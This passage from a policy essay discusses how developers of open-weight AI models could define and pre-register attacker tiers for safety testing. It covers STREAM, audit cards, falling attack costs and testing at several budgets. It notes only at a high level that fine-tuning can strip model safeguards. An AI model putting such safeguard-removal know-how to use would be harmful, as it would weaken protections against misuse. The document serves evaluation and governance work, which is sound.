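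McCaslin and colleagues tested their standard, STREAM, before publishing it. Five people used a late draft to score two model reports, and the researchers clarified the wording in response. Zhang's tiers could be tested the same way with little effort. Several people could separately assign a tier to the same description of an attacker, and their disagreements would show which definitions need revision. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later compared three companies' model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which shows that outsiders can apply the checklist to published documents without the companies' help.

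McCaslin and colleagues also describe "Audit Cards", which would record the resources available for an evaluation, including computing and data, and a checklist that asks evaluators to register their analysis and specify their computing budget. Readers could use these details to judge how hard the testers tried, even when the developer hasn't described an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues cite safety testing papers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, on evaluation methods, capability thresholds and sensitive information, but not for a scale of attackers.

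A scale from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, may be closer to what open-weight testing needs. According to Zhang, it separates individuals from groups and rates each on AI research, training models, customising models and biological research. Because it rates customisation separately from biology, the scale can describe an attacker who is skilled at modifying models but knows nothing about pathogens.

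### Who would set a minimum

Regulators could go further and require every developer to test against at least one specified attacker. No detailed public proposal seems to do this for attackers who modify open-weight models. NIST's draft comes fairly close by suggesting that government agencies could give developers threat profiles, but it is voluntary and contains no profile that specifies the attacker's budget. In RAND's later work on security, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protection an organisation would need against a given adversary, but they let the organisation decide which adversary that is.

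Other industries offer some guidance on how to enforce a minimum. In a study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors, RAND identifies four elements that make companies comply: capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a means of enforcement. Zhang's plan mostly supplies the checks. The independent body could verify that a developer tested against the hobbyist it had registered, but it couldn't rule that a hobbyist was insufficient unless someone else set a requirement.

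### The case for fixing the attacker

Common tiers would make results easier to compare. Zhang cites research on ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, which found that correlations between six agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in which attributes the agencies assessed explained 38 percent of the divergence. This is decent evidence that a shared list of attributes helps, but the benefit may be limited because most of the divergence had other causes. For example, two developers could agree on an attacker with $50,000 and still disagree about which benchmark to use.

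Fixing the attacker in advance would also prevent a developer from choosing an attacker to suit the test results. For gpt-oss, a dated registry entry would have shown, with almost no effort, whether OpenAI specified the attacker before testing. Even an honest team would benefit, because it can easily persuade itself that a failed test was unrealistic once it knows that the failure would delay a release.

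Registration protects less well against a company that intends to deceive. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which they say purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A company willing to hide results could also register a false plan, so Zhang's audits matter as much as the registry.

### Costs that fall after release

Attacks get cheaper, so a tier that seems reasonable on release day may soon be out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the cost of altering a model fell at the same rate, work that costs $400,000 today would cost $50,000 in two years. This is only an illustration, because the estimate is for training models rather than attacking them.

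An attacker's $50,000 will buy more in 2028 than it does now. That is a better argument against relying on old test results than against fixing a budget. A developer could set a higher budget to make its result hold for longer, but it would have to decide how far ahead to look. For a result that holds for two years, it could test at $400,000 now.

Skill tiers become outdated when software automates work that once required expertise. Zhang reserves the alteration of weights for experts, but 10a Labs found that software had automated the production of models with weakened safeguards by November 2025. Someone who can run such software can now do what the scale reserves for people two tiers higher. The definitions should therefore be revised regularly, perhaps once a year, on dates fixed in advance. Otherwise, a developer might revise its definition of the attacker just before a difficult test.

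### Different risks and sensitive details

Using the same minimum attacker for every risk would be a poor choice. A criminal group may want to finish a cyberattack within a week, while someone working on a biological weapon may need many months. Common tiers largely avoid this problem because developers can use the same scale and choose a different profile for each risk, as Zhang does in the two examples.

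Developers might also worry about what a published profile reveals. If a company announces that it stopped testing at $50,000, a group with $200,000 learns that the company hasn't checked what that much money could do. But the group could find out by experimenting on the downloaded model, so the announcement helps it little. STREAM lets developers omit more sensitive details, such as those of a weapon, from a public report if they give them to an independent party, which then provides a statement for the report. Zhang would also redact some information from the registry.

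### Testing only to the tier

Developers could easily treat a minimum attacker budget as a maximum. If a regulator required tests against an attacker with $50,000, a developer would have little reason to spend $60,000, especially if it had to report a bad result. The EU Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation only partly guards against this.

The problem is worse for open-weight models because, as Casper and colleagues conclude, anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive. A pass at $50,000 means that the testers didn't break the safeguards for that sum. It doesn't show whether breaking them would take $60,000 or $6 million, which would justify very different decisions about release.

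Reporting results at several budgets would answer most of this objection. A developer might test at $1,000, $50,000 and $1 million, the upper limits of Zhang's three lowest money tiers, and publish all three scores. Readers worried about hobbyists could look at the lowest budget, and those worried about organised groups could look at the highest. The exact boundaries between tiers would matter less, and the developer couldn't pick a single convenient budget. The developer would need to keep the testers' skill, data and time constant, or report how they changed, so that readers knew what caused any improvement.

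The main drawback is the cost of the largest test. A million dollars is little for Meta or OpenAI but may be more than a university group can spend on an entire model. Smaller developers could run the two cheaper tests and extrapolate, as Microsoft's framework suggests, or ask a government institute to run the expensive one. If they could do neither, they should at least state the highest budget they tested, so that nobody assumes the model is safe at tiers they didn't test.
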